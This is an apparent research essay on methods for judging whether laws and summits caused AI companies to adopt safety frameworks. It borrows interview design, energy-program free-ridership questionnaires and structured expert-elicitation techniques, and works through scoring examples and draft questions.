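The researchers defended their sample size by noting that few people worked in the field, and that other interview studies had stopped producing new themes at similar or smaller numbers. The first reason is sound, but the second gives only limited support because the number needed depends on how varied the people and the subject are.

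Their order of questioning also needs changing. They showed people a table of ways companies might influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. People may have thought of these because they were in the table, although they didn't all endorse everything in it. Procedural obstruction and overloading officials with information each came up only once. A list ensures everyone considers the same options, but it can't show what people would have mentioned without help. An interviewer can get both kinds of answer by asking an open question before showing the list.

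Other parts of the study are worth copying. The interviewer asked for examples whenever someone said that companies used a particular method. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and two others settled their disagreements. The team also compared the interviews with news reports, academic research and other public material.

Its approach to confidentiality is harder to copy in a study of a single company. The researchers obtained written and oral consent, removed identifying details from the transcripts, and described people only by role. Thousands of people fit the description "a congressional staffer," but "the person who approved the Preparedness team's budget" probably identifies one. The interviewer should agree on the description with each witness, and may need something as vague as "a person familiar with the budget," though readers will then know less about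 how the witness could have known.

Wei and colleagues eventually deleted all identifiable data. Deletion protects witnesses if records leak or a court demands them, but then no one can check the interviewer's reading against the originals. Before the first interview, the interviewer should decide whether to delete the data, and should tell witnesses what the promise covers. Widner's program asks permission before using quotes or identifying details, and she thinks this can make people more willing to talk.

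### The order of the interview

Much of the advice on interviewing executives and officials rests on experience. Huber and Power (1985), in *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, noted that researchers often relied on managers' recollections but had done little to describe or examine the method. They reviewed the sources of error and offered guidelines for reducing them. Nearly 40 years later, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo acknowledge that their own advice still needs testing. The order below is therefore a reasonable but unproven procedure.

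**Reading the documents helps an interviewer make sense of conflicting accounts.** Widner describes two witnesses who seemed to disagree about when Liberia set up its system for managing the 2014 Ebola outbreak. One pointed to a visit by American health officials in July, the other to a meeting with the president in late August. Records showed that both events had happened, and that on August 10 the president had appointed someone to run the system. The interviewer could then ask whether something had gone wrong in between. Without the records, one witness would have seemed to have the date wrong.

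Rebuilding the timeline can help insiders remember what happened. Widner cites research by Norman Bradburn and colleagues suggesting that people can't retrieve about 20 percent of critical details after one year, and 60 percent after five. The Bletchley summit was more than three years ago. Widner finds that reminders of events and places help more than dates do, so "the week the UK's request arrived" is a better prompt than "mid-September." The memory figures come from research on surveys, while the advice about prompts comes mainly from experience.

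In one of two interviews from late 2015, the interviewer asked how useful the US military had been for logistics during the Ebola outbreak. The interviewee called its work irrelevant because the epidemic had ended before its treatment units were ready. The other interview began by going back to August and September 2014, when cases were rising fast, and the answer included the forecast of more than a million infections that the military had been preparing for. The comparison illustrates how a question can remind people of what they knew at the time, but since it isn't an experiment, the two answers may have differed for other reasons.

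The interviewer should start with an open question, such as "How did the company come to write this policy?", and avoid mentioning the summit. Gonzalez-Ocantos did this when studying whether human rights groups had changed judges' minds by teaching them international law. He began by asking a judge how he had thought about human rights cases in the 1990s, and planned to ask about the groups only at the end. The judge brought up their role in answering the first question, which was better evidence than agreement with a suggestion would have been. If an OpenAI employee describes the framework's origins in detail without mentioning the UK, that is also informative, though the employee may not have known about the request.

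The interviewer needs to ask separately about other explanations. Questions might cover what the team knew about Anthropic's policy, what customers wanted, and whether any test result had worried staff. Otherwise the interview will produce evidence only about the cause the interviewer already had in mind.

**The interviewer should ask what nearly stopped the safeguard.** Asking "When were you least sure this would happen?" takes people back to when they didn't know the outcome, which may reduce hindsight bias. But dwelling on obstacles might make the safeguard seem more fragile than it was, and outside pressure more necessary. The interviewer should therefore also ask what was already pushing the work forward, and who would have objected if the company had dropped it.

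**The counterfactual question should come last.** By then the witness has described the plans, budget and objections, and can use them in the answer. But earlier questions can distort later answers. Research has found this effect in surveys, though Widner knows of no comparable research on long interviews. She recommends telling people when a topic has taken up a lot of the conversation. The interviewer could say, "We've talked a lot about the UK, but other things may have mattered more," then ask what a similar company would have done, and then ask about the witness's own.

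### Wording the questions

A leading question shows which answer the interviewer expects. A question can also go wrong by assuming a cause, combining two issues or using words that people understand differently.

| Poor wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "You would have published this anyway, wouldn't you?" | Suggests the answer | "Suppose the UK had never asked for your policies. What, if anything, would you have published by the end of 2023?" |
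| "How important was the UK's request?" | Assumes that it played a part | "What set the work going?" |
| "Did the summit make the policy faster and stronger?" | Asks two things at once | "What publication date did you have before the request?" Then, separately: "Which limits were in the draft at that point?" |
| "Were you under a lot of pressure?" | "A lot" and "pressure" are vague | "Who outside the company asked you about the policy that autumn?" |

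The interviewer can first ask what existed on paper before the request. If there was no date or draft, the witness should be free to say so.

An interviewer's reactions can lead a witness as much as the questions can. An interviewer who says "That's exactly what we suspected" signals what the witness should say more of. Widner suggests neutral replies, such as thanking people and saying that details like these are useful. Such replies encourage a fuller answer without favoring one side.

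The interviewer should record the witness's full answer to the counterfactual question. A witness might say, "We would probably have published it by spring, but without the limits on release." Shortening that to "yes" would lose both the delay and the weaker policy. The interviewer should then ask what the answer is based on, with questions such as "What had the company already done that makes you think so?" and "Is there anything from the time that would show it?"

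## Scored questionnaires used in energy programs

Many US utilities pay their customers to buy efficient equipment. The money comes from everyone's bills, so regulators want to know how much of it goes to people who would have bought the same equipment anyway. Evaluators call these people free riders. They usually identify them by asking customers, and over the decades they have developed detailed rules for turning the answers into a number. Similar rules might help an interviewer who has been told that a company would probably have published its policy anyway, but a few months later and with weaker limits.

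Peters and McRae, in *Free-Ridership Measurement Is Out of Sync with Program Logic*, a 2008 conference paper, explain why regulators became suspicious. Some program staff had offered rebates for efficient equipment they found already installed in buildings. Many efficient products pay for themselves in under two years, so customers have a good reason to buy them without help. Early participants also tend to be people who could have afforded the equipment on their own. Utilities also have a stake in free-ridership estimates, because some can't recover costs or earn a bonus on savings that evaluators attribute to free riders.

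*Estimating Net Savings* (Violette and Rathbun, 2014) defines a program's gross savings as the energy participants save through it, whatever their reasons for taking part. Net savings are the savings the program caused. The net-to-gross ratio is net savings divided by gross savings. If participants save 1,000 megawatt-hours and free riders account for 300 of them, the ratio is 0.7. Many evaluators also add spillover, the energy people save because of the program but without a rebate, as when a neighbor copies a participant. With 100 megawatt-hours of spillover, the ratio rises to 0.8.

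### From one question to a battery

Degens, Castor and Kociolek (2013), in *Energy Trust Free Ridership Methodology*, recall that evaluators once asked just one yes-or-no question, "Would you have done it without the program?" A factory manager who would have bought half as many motors, chosen a cheaper kind and waited a year could truthfully answer yes or no.

Violette and Rathbun define a total free rider as a customer who would have done exactly the same thing at the same time without the program. A partial free rider would have bought fewer units or less efficient ones, and a deferred free rider would have bought later. Evaluators therefore added questions about quantity, efficiency and timing.

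Timing can greatly change the share of savings credited to a program. Suppose a rebate persuades a customer to buy an efficient motor three years early, and the motor lasts 15 years. The program deserves credit for all the savings in the first year, but only about 20 percent over the motor's life, because the customer would have had an efficient motor for the other 12 years anyway.

Evaluators also ask about intentions. They ask whether the purchase was already in the budget and when the customer first heard of the program, since a rebate can't have influenced a purchase made before the customer knew about it. They ask how much the rebate mattered compared with other factors, such as the age of the old equipment. If a customer calls the rebate decisive but says they would have made the same purchase without it, the interviewer should ask about the contradiction on the spot.

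Cook's *Attribution Methodology Wars*, a 2008 comparison of methods, reports that Massachusetts regulators commissioned a standard questionnaire in 2002 and that California later developed its own. Regulators still want this kind of research. The Pennsylvania PUC (2026), the state's utility regulator, devotes a section of its evaluation framework to acceptable ways to do it.

### Scoring one customer

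The US Department of Energy's Uniform Methods Project is a collection of guides to measuring energy savings. Its current chapter on net savings, which the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) published in 2017, describes the method Illinois uses for business customers. Evaluators there calculate three scores, each from 0 (not a free rider) to 1 (a full free rider).

Imagine a factory manager who used a rebate to replace 20 worn-out motors, saving 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

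1. The manager rates the importance of several factors from 0 to 10. The highest rating for any part of the program is 8, for the rebate. The highest for anything else is also 8, for the age of the old motors. Illinois allows two formulas. Evaluators can use the program's rating alone, which gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, or compare it with the other rating, which gives 1 − 8/(8 + 8) = 0.5.
2. The manager divides 100 points between the program and everything else, and gives the program 40. The score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6.
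3. The manager puts the likelihood of buying the same motors without the program at 7 out of 10. The score is 0.7.

With equal weights, the manager's free-ridership score is 50 percent if evaluators use the program's rating alone and 60 percent if they compare the two ratings. The table shows the scores under other rules. Every row except the second uses the program's rating alone. The weights and the ways of handling "don't know" are illustrations, not Illinois policy.

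| Rule | Free-rider score | Savings credited to the program (kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50,000 |
| Equal weights, comparing the two ratings | 60% | 40,000 |
| Likelihood counts double | 55% | 45,000 |
| "Don't know" on likelihood, left out | 40% | 60,000 |
| "Don't know" on likelihood, scored as 0 | 27% | 73,000 |
| "Don't know" on likelihood, scored as 1 | 60% | 40,000 |

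Doubling a weight changes the result here by five points, while the treatment of one missing answer can change it by 33. The choice of formula matters most for customers who rate everything highly. For example, a customer who gives 10 to both the rebate and the old motors gets a first score of 0 under one formula and 0.5 under the other.

### The same customer under other rules

Energy Trust, where Degens and colleagues worked, runs efficiency programs in Oregon and prefers a shorter survey. Staff call customers for about five minutes, roughly a month after the rebate check arrives. Half of the score depends on what the customer would have done without the program. The same project adds 50 percent, a partly efficient one adds 25, and one with no significant efficiency adds 0. The other half depends on the customer's rating, from 1 to 5, of the most influential part of the program. A rating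 of 5 adds nothing, and a rating of 1 adds 50 percent.

If the factory manager would have done the same project and rates the rebate at 4, the score is 50 + 12.5, or 62.5 percent. Energy Trust also asks businesses that give the first answer whether they would have found the money for the whole cost. If the manager says no, the first half of the score falls to 0 under a 2012 version of the method that NREL describes, leaving a total of 12.5 percent. Under the 2013 rules, staff treat the answer as "don't know," which gives a range from 12.5 to 62.5 percent, and they use the midpoint, 37.5 percent, which is three times the 2012 score for the same answers.

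Degens and colleagues justify the midpoint with an old principle of probability, that all possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favor one. This is defensible for an average over many customers, but it hides differences between individuals. A customer with no idea what they would have done gets the same score as one who is sure the project would have been partly efficient. Someone who gives two contradictory answers can score 50 percent, the same as someone who gives two moderate, consistent ones.

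NREL also describes a table that assigns a score to each pattern of answers to six questions. A customer who would soon have installed all the same equipment with money already in the budget scores only 50 percent. Only a customer who had already ordered or installed the equipment can score 100 percent. NREL calls such scores somewhat arbitrary and recommends testing how much other reasonable scores would change the result. It also suggests having several evaluators score the same answers independently, although they could all agree on a bad rule.

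### How well the questionnaires perform

Few people outside an evaluation can check its scores. Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020), in *Not adding up*, reviewed 120 US evaluations, 100 for their methods and 20 for their estimates. Among the first 100, the reports that explained how they estimated free ridership used surveys, sometimes with other methods such as sales models. None of the 100 used a randomized experiment or a close substitute. Even when a report printed its questionnaire, readers couldn't calculate a score from the answers, because the evaluators hadn't published the formula and its assumptions. About 72 percent of the studies that estimated free ridership didn't specify whether they counted partial or deferred free riders.

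The estimates vary widely. In the second group, an evaluation of home air conditioning in Connecticut put free ridership between 26 and 42 percent, while one of home heating and cooling in Maryland put it between 63 and 67 percent. Maryland's customers may have needed the money less, or the evaluators may have scored similar answers differently, but nobody can tell which without the formulas.

Froio and colleagues also object to the way evaluators add up percentages. Suppose nine shops each save 10 megawatt-hours because of a program, and a free-riding factory saves 910. The factory is 10 percent of the participants but accounts for 91 percent of the savings. An evaluator who subtracts 10 percent from the total savings will credit the program with 900 megawatt-hours, ten times the 90 it actually saved.

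Estimates from other methods suggest that high free ridership is at least plausible. Froio and colleagues cite a study of Mexican subsidies for refrigerators and air conditioners that compared participants with people who fell short of the eligibility thresholds. It found that about half of the participants would have bought the appliances anyway. A study of a Norwegian program put the share at about 70 percent, and an Italian survey of 3,000 households put it at up to 70 percent. But these are different programs, so their results can't show whether an American questionnaire was accurate for the program it covered. To check that, an evaluator would have to use both a questionnaire and another method on the same program, as researchers have done with job training and business grants.

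Peters and McRae think that self-reports exaggerate free ridership because taking part changes how people see themselves, a reason similar to the one the Nairobi researchers gave. Someone who has installed efficient lighting now feels like the kind of person who wouldn't have needed a rebate, especially if the experience was good. They conclude that the better a program is at making efficiency normal, the more of its participants will say they would have acted without it.

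Customers can also miss a program's influence on other people. If a utility trained the contractor who recommended the motors, the manager may honestly say that the utility had no influence. Participants may also overstate a program's effect to keep the rebates coming, though NREL notes that evaluators haven't widely documented this. Or they may overstate it to please an interviewer who seems to want thanks.

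The argument that self-reports exaggerate free ridership is based on general psychological theories, not on measurements of free riders. Since the experiments in Nairobi and Nigeria found errors in opposite directions, a regulator can't safely reduce every survey's estimate by a fixed amount.

Peters and McRae would stop asking participants what they would have done without the rebate and use market share instead. If 40 percent of the motors sold are already efficient, a regulator would assume that 40 percent of participants are free riders. They accept that this estimate could be too low, since people who already want an efficient motor are likely to seek out the rebate, but they expect spillover to offset at least some of the error.

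Defenders of the surveys, whose case NREL summarizes, reply that social scientists have long known about these biases and have ways to reduce them. They also say that critics shouldn't judge careful surveys by careless ones, and that other methods have biases too. Sales data, for example, will mislead if the shops that share their figures differ from those that don't. These are good reasons to write better questionnaires, but the biases can still be large even when researchers know about them.

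The practical case for surveys is stronger. As Cook points out, statistical models need many participants and comparable non-participants, and neither exists for an industrial plant unlike any other. Waite (2024) argues in *The inscrutable baseline and the problem of attribution* that randomly exposing people to a program isn't viable in most cases either. Researchers studying AI companies face much the same problem as an evaluator studying one unusual plant.

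### Methods for very large customers

For the largest and most complicated projects, California's evaluators supplement a standard survey with program files and interviews. The files may include a letter from the utility's representative recording what the customer had planned to do without the rebate. The evaluators interview the decision-maker, the vendor and the utility's staff, and may ask the customer's employees in other states what equipment they install where there is no rebate. The score has to fit a consistent account of the whole decision. A researcher studying AI safeguards could similarly ask whether a company applies the same safeguard in countries that don't require it.

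In *Show Me Your Moves* (2014), Collins and Eddy go further and try to avoid hypothetical questions. Their survey is for large firms where several people share a decision. The interviewer first asks how the firm approves investments, what usually stops it from saving energy, and how it already manages energy use, and only then turns to the project and the program's part in it. If the project fits the firm's usual practice, the firm was probably inclined to do it anyway. If it needed an exception, something changed, and the interviewer can ask what. By then the respondent has supplied most of the relevant facts, which makes it harder to exaggerate or play down the program's influence.

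They acknowledge that their approach has a weakness, because business as usual may itself result from earlier contact with the utility. A repeat customer can then look like a free rider because a previous program worked. A company that wrote its first safety framework because of the Bletchley summit could likewise look like a free rider in a study of SB 53.

### A draft battery for an AI safeguard

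Suppose a developer published its first safety framework in November 2025, two months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. These untested draft questions combine the Illinois battery with Collins and Eddy's approach.

| Subject | Draft question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | "Take the last two safety measures the company adopted before 2025. Who proposed each one, and how long did approval take?" | Open |
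| Plans | "Before the bill appeared in January 2025, did the framework have a draft, an owner, a budget or a publication date?" | Yes, no or don't know for each, with a document if one exists |
| Influence | "How important was each of these: the bill, customers, other developers' frameworks, your own test results?" | 0 to 10 for each |
| Timing | "Suppose the legislature had rejected SB 53 in September 2025. When would the company have published a framework?" | By the end of 2025; in 2026; later; never; don't know |
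| Strength | "In that case, would it have included risk levels that block a release? Outside testing? A report with each new model? A promise to disclose serious incidents?" | Yes, no or don't know for each |
| Persistence | "Would those terms still be in force at the end of 2027?" | Yes; weaker; dropped; don't know. Then ask again, supposing that the main rival had dropped its own |
| Consistency | "You rated the bill 9 out of 10 but said nothing would have changed without it. What did the bill do?" | Open; ask only if answers conflict |

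The questions on timing and strength closely match the energy questions about deferred and partial free riders. Energy programs offer no good model for questions about persistence. An installed motor keeps saving energy, but a company can quickly rewrite a policy. Only about 17 percent of the evaluations in Froio and colleagues' first group estimated free ridership, spillover or wider market effects over time.

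Suppose an insider answers that the framework would have come out in 2026, with three of the four terms, and doesn't know whether it would have lasted. On a scale where 1 means the same result without the law, an evaluator might score the delay at 0.5, the terms at 0.75 and persistence anywhere from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the overall score is between 42 and 75 percent. If persistence counts double, because lasting protection seems more important than a few months' delay, the range widens to between 31 and 81 percent.

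The midpoint of the first range is 58 percent, which would look precise in a report but wouldn't help readers. A more useful report would say that the insider expected a framework in 2026 without one of the four terms, and couldn't say whether the framework would have lasted. An interviewer who needs scores to compare many cases should publish the separate answers alongside the scores.

### Problems with the transfer

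Peters and McRae explain that when a customer who bought a ten-horsepower motor scores 75 percent, evaluators mean that three-quarters of hundreds of similar customers would have bought the motor without the program, not that this customer would have bought three-quarters of a motor. An AI company made one decision about one framework, and there aren't hundreds of companies like it. A reader could take its score of 75 percent as the probability that it would have made the same decision anyway, or as a sign that it would have adopted a weaker policy or acted later. Each reading would mean something different for a legislator.

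Missing answers do more damage when there are few respondents. In a survey of 500 customers, different people will be unsure about different things, and most will have a view on each question. Five insiders at one company are likely to be ignorant of the same thing, such as what the board would have done in 2027. If all five answer "don't know" on persistence, the equal-weights range is still 33 points wide, however many colleagues the interviewer adds. Averaging doesn't resolve disagreements either. If one insider says the framework would certainly have appeared and another says it certainly wouldn't, the average is 50 percent, even though at least one of them is wrong.

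Energy evaluators can weight a factory more heavily than a shop because they measure both in kilowatt-hours. Outside testing and a promise to disclose incidents have no common unit, so any weights will reflect the evaluator's own view of which safeguards matter.

The most serious difference is that insiders know how their answers will be used. A customer on a five-minute call has already received the check and probably doesn't know that a regulator will use a net-to-gross ratio. A policy manager at an AI company can guess that answering "by the end of 2025" will help opponents of the next bill. Collins and Eddy's method works partly because respondents don't realize at first that the program's influence is the subject. It would be difficult to hide this from an AI company's staff, and hiding it would be hard to reconcile with asking for their informed consent.

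The energy literature also recommends that evaluators disclose how each answer affects the score. This is right for readers, but it shows a prepared witness which answers are most convenient. The interviewer can fix the scoring rules in writing before the first interview, withhold them from witnesses, and publish them with the results. That prevents the interviewer from choosing a formula to suit the answers. It won't stop a communications team from working out which answer suits the company, so the interviewer should also ask to see the draft from before January 2025.

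## Asking for probabilities, before and after the decision

Insiders usually answer counterfactual questions in words. They say that the company would "probably" have published its framework without the law, which could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. Suppose one insider means 55 percent and another means 90. If the law made publication certain, it raised the chances by 45 points according to the first insider and 10 according to the second, but the interviewer has recorded the same answer from both. Words can also exaggerate a disagreement. "Probably" at 55 percent and "probably not" at 45 sound like opposites, though the estimates are only 10 points apart.

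Asking insiders for numerical probabilities helps, but less so when they are nearly certain. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a small experiment on a training course. Participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, normally a 33-minute trip, and gave an upper limit for the journey time. Some gave a limit they were 95 percent confident in, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' limits averaged about 90 minutes. An insider's "95 percent" may therefore mean little more than "very likely."

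### Dividing 100 points

The interviewer can list the possible outcomes, such as the same framework, a later one or none, and ask the insider to divide 100 points among them. The outcomes must not overlap, and the way the list divides them can affect the answers. O'Hagan asked people how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. They gave "fewer than 60" an average probability of 7.7 percent when it was one category, and a total of 10.4 percent when he split it in two. The sample was small, but the result fits a known tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed categories. A list with one row for "same" and five for ways the framework might have differed will tend to make the law look more important than the insider believes it was.

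Asking in stages reduces this problem. An insider might give a 70 percent chance that the company would have published any framework by December, and a 60 percent chance that such a framework would have had the same limits. The chance of a framework with the same limits by December is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent.

Interviewers should also avoid suggesting numbers. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both. Asking an insider "Was it more like 80 percent?" could push the answer up in the same way. To get a publication date without suggesting one, the interviewer can ask for the earliest and latest plausible dates, then for the date that publication was equally likely to fall before or after.

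### IDEA

Several insiders will give several sets of numbers, which someone has to combine. The IDEA protocol is named after its steps (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate):

1. Each person studies the question and the evidence, then privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The group discusses the reasons for them and checks that everyone understood the question in the same way.
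3. Each person privately makes a second estimate, which doesn't have to match anyone else's.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, such as an average.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings and coral bleaching. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the estimates after the events. The combined estimates almost always scored better than individual ones. Discussion improved the combined estimates further and cleared up questions that participants had interpreted differently.

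*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used IDEA for yes-or-no outcomes. Five groups of five people judged whether 25 published findings in social and behavioral science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. They spent about 15 minutes working alone on each finding and 15 discussing it. Their estimates were on the correct side of 50 percent in 84 percent of cases, and people who considered a wider range of reasons did better. Every group used IDEA, so this figure can't show how much the procedure helped. Forecasters in other projects got between 58 and 86 percent right with simple surveys or betting markets. Wintle and colleagues also mention that in cancer research, 73 percent of experts' forecasts predicted success for five repeated studies, none of which succeeded.

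At a company, removing the names may not hide who gave each estimate. If four colleagues take part, they can probably guess who wrote "10 percent." The facilitator could hold separate calls and pass on only the reasons, though people would then be less able to question one another.

### SHELF

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private estimates but ends with one that the group agrees on. O'Hagan, who helped develop it, recommends four to eight experts. They receive training and a dossier of evidence, so that they don't rely too heavily on recent or memorable facts. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, then a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then quartiles, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. The facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion. The group then decides what a rational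 impartial observer would believe after hearing it. People can do this without giving up their own opinions, and O'Hagan writes that every group he has worked with has managed to agree.

A group's agreed probability may not show how the group reached it. In a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20 percent chance of a rise of more than 4 percent, although only one of them had privately put the chance below 25 percent. The experts had reasons, but nobody recorded them, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

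O'Hagan says it isn't possible to tell which procedure is the most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many real experts to different procedures and ask them questions whose answers later became known. For a company, the choice may depend more on differences in rank among the experts. O'Hagan advises against inviting an expert who will naturally defer to another, which would exclude many pairs of managers and subordinates. IDEA is probably safer for such pairs because experts make their second estimates privately.

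### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or soon will. For each quantity, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth. The analyst scores them on accuracy, meaning whether the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and on how narrow the ranges are. Experts with better scores get more weight on the questions of interest, and some may get none.

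*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on 80 percent of the test questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke has an obvious interest in this result, but the data are public.

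The advantage was smaller for single best guesses. When the researchers averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights and 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Combining full ranges with equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13 percent larger than performance weights did (1.65 / 1.46 ≈ 1.13), so most of the improvement over averaging medians came from combining full ranges.

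If an interviewer asks two insiders when the framework would have appeared, and one is fairly sure of early 2026 while the other is fairly sure of early 2028, averaging their best guesses gives early 2027, a date that both consider unlikely. Combining their full ranges would keep both possibilities.

Performance weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. When the weights were calculated from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were used.

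### What can stand in for the missing answer

All of these scores depend on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that even ordinary expert studies can rarely be checked on the quantities they were meant to estimate. A counterfactual cannot be checked at all, so an interviewer can only score answers to related questions.

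Some test questions can come from the company's own past. The interviewer might ask for the probability that the company finished all its planned outside tests before a particular release, or that the safety team had filled half its approved jobs by June 2025, and then check the records. The Brier score is a common way to grade such answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Wintle and colleagues consider average scores unstable with fewer than 20 questions, and used 25.

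A head of safety may do well on these questions only because they remember the answers, so it is better to ask about other teams' decisions. Most of the records are available only from the company, which may refuse to share them. More fundamentally, someone who is good at predicting what a company does under the pressures it faces can still be bad at imagining one of those pressures gone. In Nairobi, the women judged other applicants' chances well but their own badly.

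Another substitute is to study a case in which an expected pressure disappeared. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, in September 2024. Researchers could compare what companies had planned to do if the bill failed with what they then did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, mention a second case. The government rescinded President Biden's mandatory executive order on AI, while companies' voluntary commitments to the White House remained in place. The researchers had scored companies' conduct up to the end of 2024, before the order was rescinded, so repeating the scoring could show whether conduct slipped.

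Cases where pressure collapsed are an imperfect comparison, because companies may expect new pressure to replace it. SB 53, for example, appeared only about four months after the veto. A failed bill may also have already influenced a company's policy, if the company wrote the policy while the bill was pending and saw no reason to drop it afterward.

Some researchers try to reward honesty directly. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of a company's staff say that it wouldn't have acted without a law, but the typical prediction was 20 percent. That answer earns the natural logarithm of 40/20, or 0.69. The opposite answer, with an actual share of 60 percent and a typical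 prediction of 80 percent, earns the logarithm of 60/80, or −0.29. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so they should expect their sincere answer to be the surprisingly common one.

The scheme works best with many respondents who answer independently and believe that the others are being honest. Five colleagues who have agreed on a story don't meet those conditions, and a small payment won't outweigh their interest in protecting their careers or shares. Even if the scheme works, it rewards people for reporting what they believe, which can be wrong even when everyone at the company believes it.

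A simpler method is to ask what other people would do, since respondents have less to hide about others than about themselves. Bernheim and colleagues tried this in an experiment on buying snacks. Questions about peers gave a more accurate estimate of the average effect of a price rise than questions about respondents' own choices, though the researchers suspect this was an accident. For individual snacks, answers about peers had a correlation of 0.64 with real purchases, compared with 0.75 for answers about respondents' own choices.

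### Asking before the decision

Asking people before a decision avoids the effects of hindsight and of forgetting that they changed their minds. While a bill is pending, a researcher could ask staff for the probability that the company will publish a framework by a certain date if the bill becomes law, and the probability if it fails. After that date, the researcher scores the forecast whose condition was met.

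Suppose a policy manager gives a 90 percent chance that the framework will appear if the bill passes and a 60 percent chance if it fails. The bill passes and the framework appears, so the first forecast earns a Brier score of 0.01. Nobody can score the second, because the bill didn't fail. But if researchers collect such pairs from many companies over many bills, some bills will fail, and researchers will be able to score forecasts of both kinds. Even unscored, the 60 percent estimate is useful because the manager gave it before knowing the outcome.

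The question needs careful wording because a bill may fail for reasons that also affect the company. For example, the public may have stopped worrying about AI, which could also lead the company to drop its framework. A manager who takes this into account will give a low probability that the company keeps its framework if the bill fails, even if the law itself makes no difference. A better question gives an unrelated reason for the failure, such as "Suppose the bill dies because the legislature runs out of time."

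Advance answers can be self-interested too. If legislators could read them before voting, a company that opposed the bill would want its staff to say 95 percent in both cases. An outside body, such as a university, could keep the answers sealed until after the vote. Bernheim and colleagues also point out that people asked early don't yet know everything they will know when they decide, and that being asked can change what they do. For example, a manager who has just predicted that the company will have a framework may start work on one.

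### What companies told the White House

Companies' public promises give some idea of how much visible conduct can differ from stated intentions. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

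The lowest average was for protecting model weights, at 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results section. Palantir's score could explain the gap. It is 0 percent in the text but 100 in the detailed scores, and changing one company's score from 0 to 100 raises the average of 16 companies by about 6 points.

These figures reflect the public evidence that the researchers found, not the share of promises that companies kept. A zero means that they found no adequate evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security practices. Some high scores are also too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or images automatically received full marks.

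The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some of the best scores belong to companies that would have done much of the same without the commitments. The researchers recommend that companies publish reports on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it.

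Forecasts would have made the comparison more useful. In July 2023, a researcher could have asked staff for the probability that their company would publicly document a program for detecting insider threats by the end of 2024. At most two of the 16 companies did. Thirty such questions would give a reasonably stable Brier score. But the researcher would first have to say what counts as evidence for vague promises such as "empowering trust and safety teams." Two of the paper's authors scored every company separately and initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

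### Correcting answers by their record

If forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, a researcher may be able to correct them. Bernheim and colleagues first measure how hypothetical answers relate to real choices, using only the circumstances that actually occurred. They then collect hypothetical answers with and without the change being studied, convert each into a predicted real choice, and subtract one prediction from the other.

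In their snack experiment, raising the price from 25 to 75 cents cut real purchases from 28 to 20 percent of participants, or 7.5 points before rounding. People's hypothetical answers implied a fall of 15.9 points. The researchers then pretended they had seen real sales of each of the 189 snacks at only one price. After correction, the hypothetical answers gave a fall of 7.9 points, close to the real 7.5. In a second test, on a website for small loans, the method also came close to the result of a randomized experiment, while a simple comparison of loans was wrong by a factor of two.

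Suppose staff forecasts from many past decisions fit the rule "real chance = 10 percent + 0.6 × stated chance." Staff now put the probability that a company would adopt a new safeguard at 95 percent under a law and 75 percent without one. The corrected figures are 67 and 55 percent, so the law's estimated effect falls from 20 percentage points to 12.

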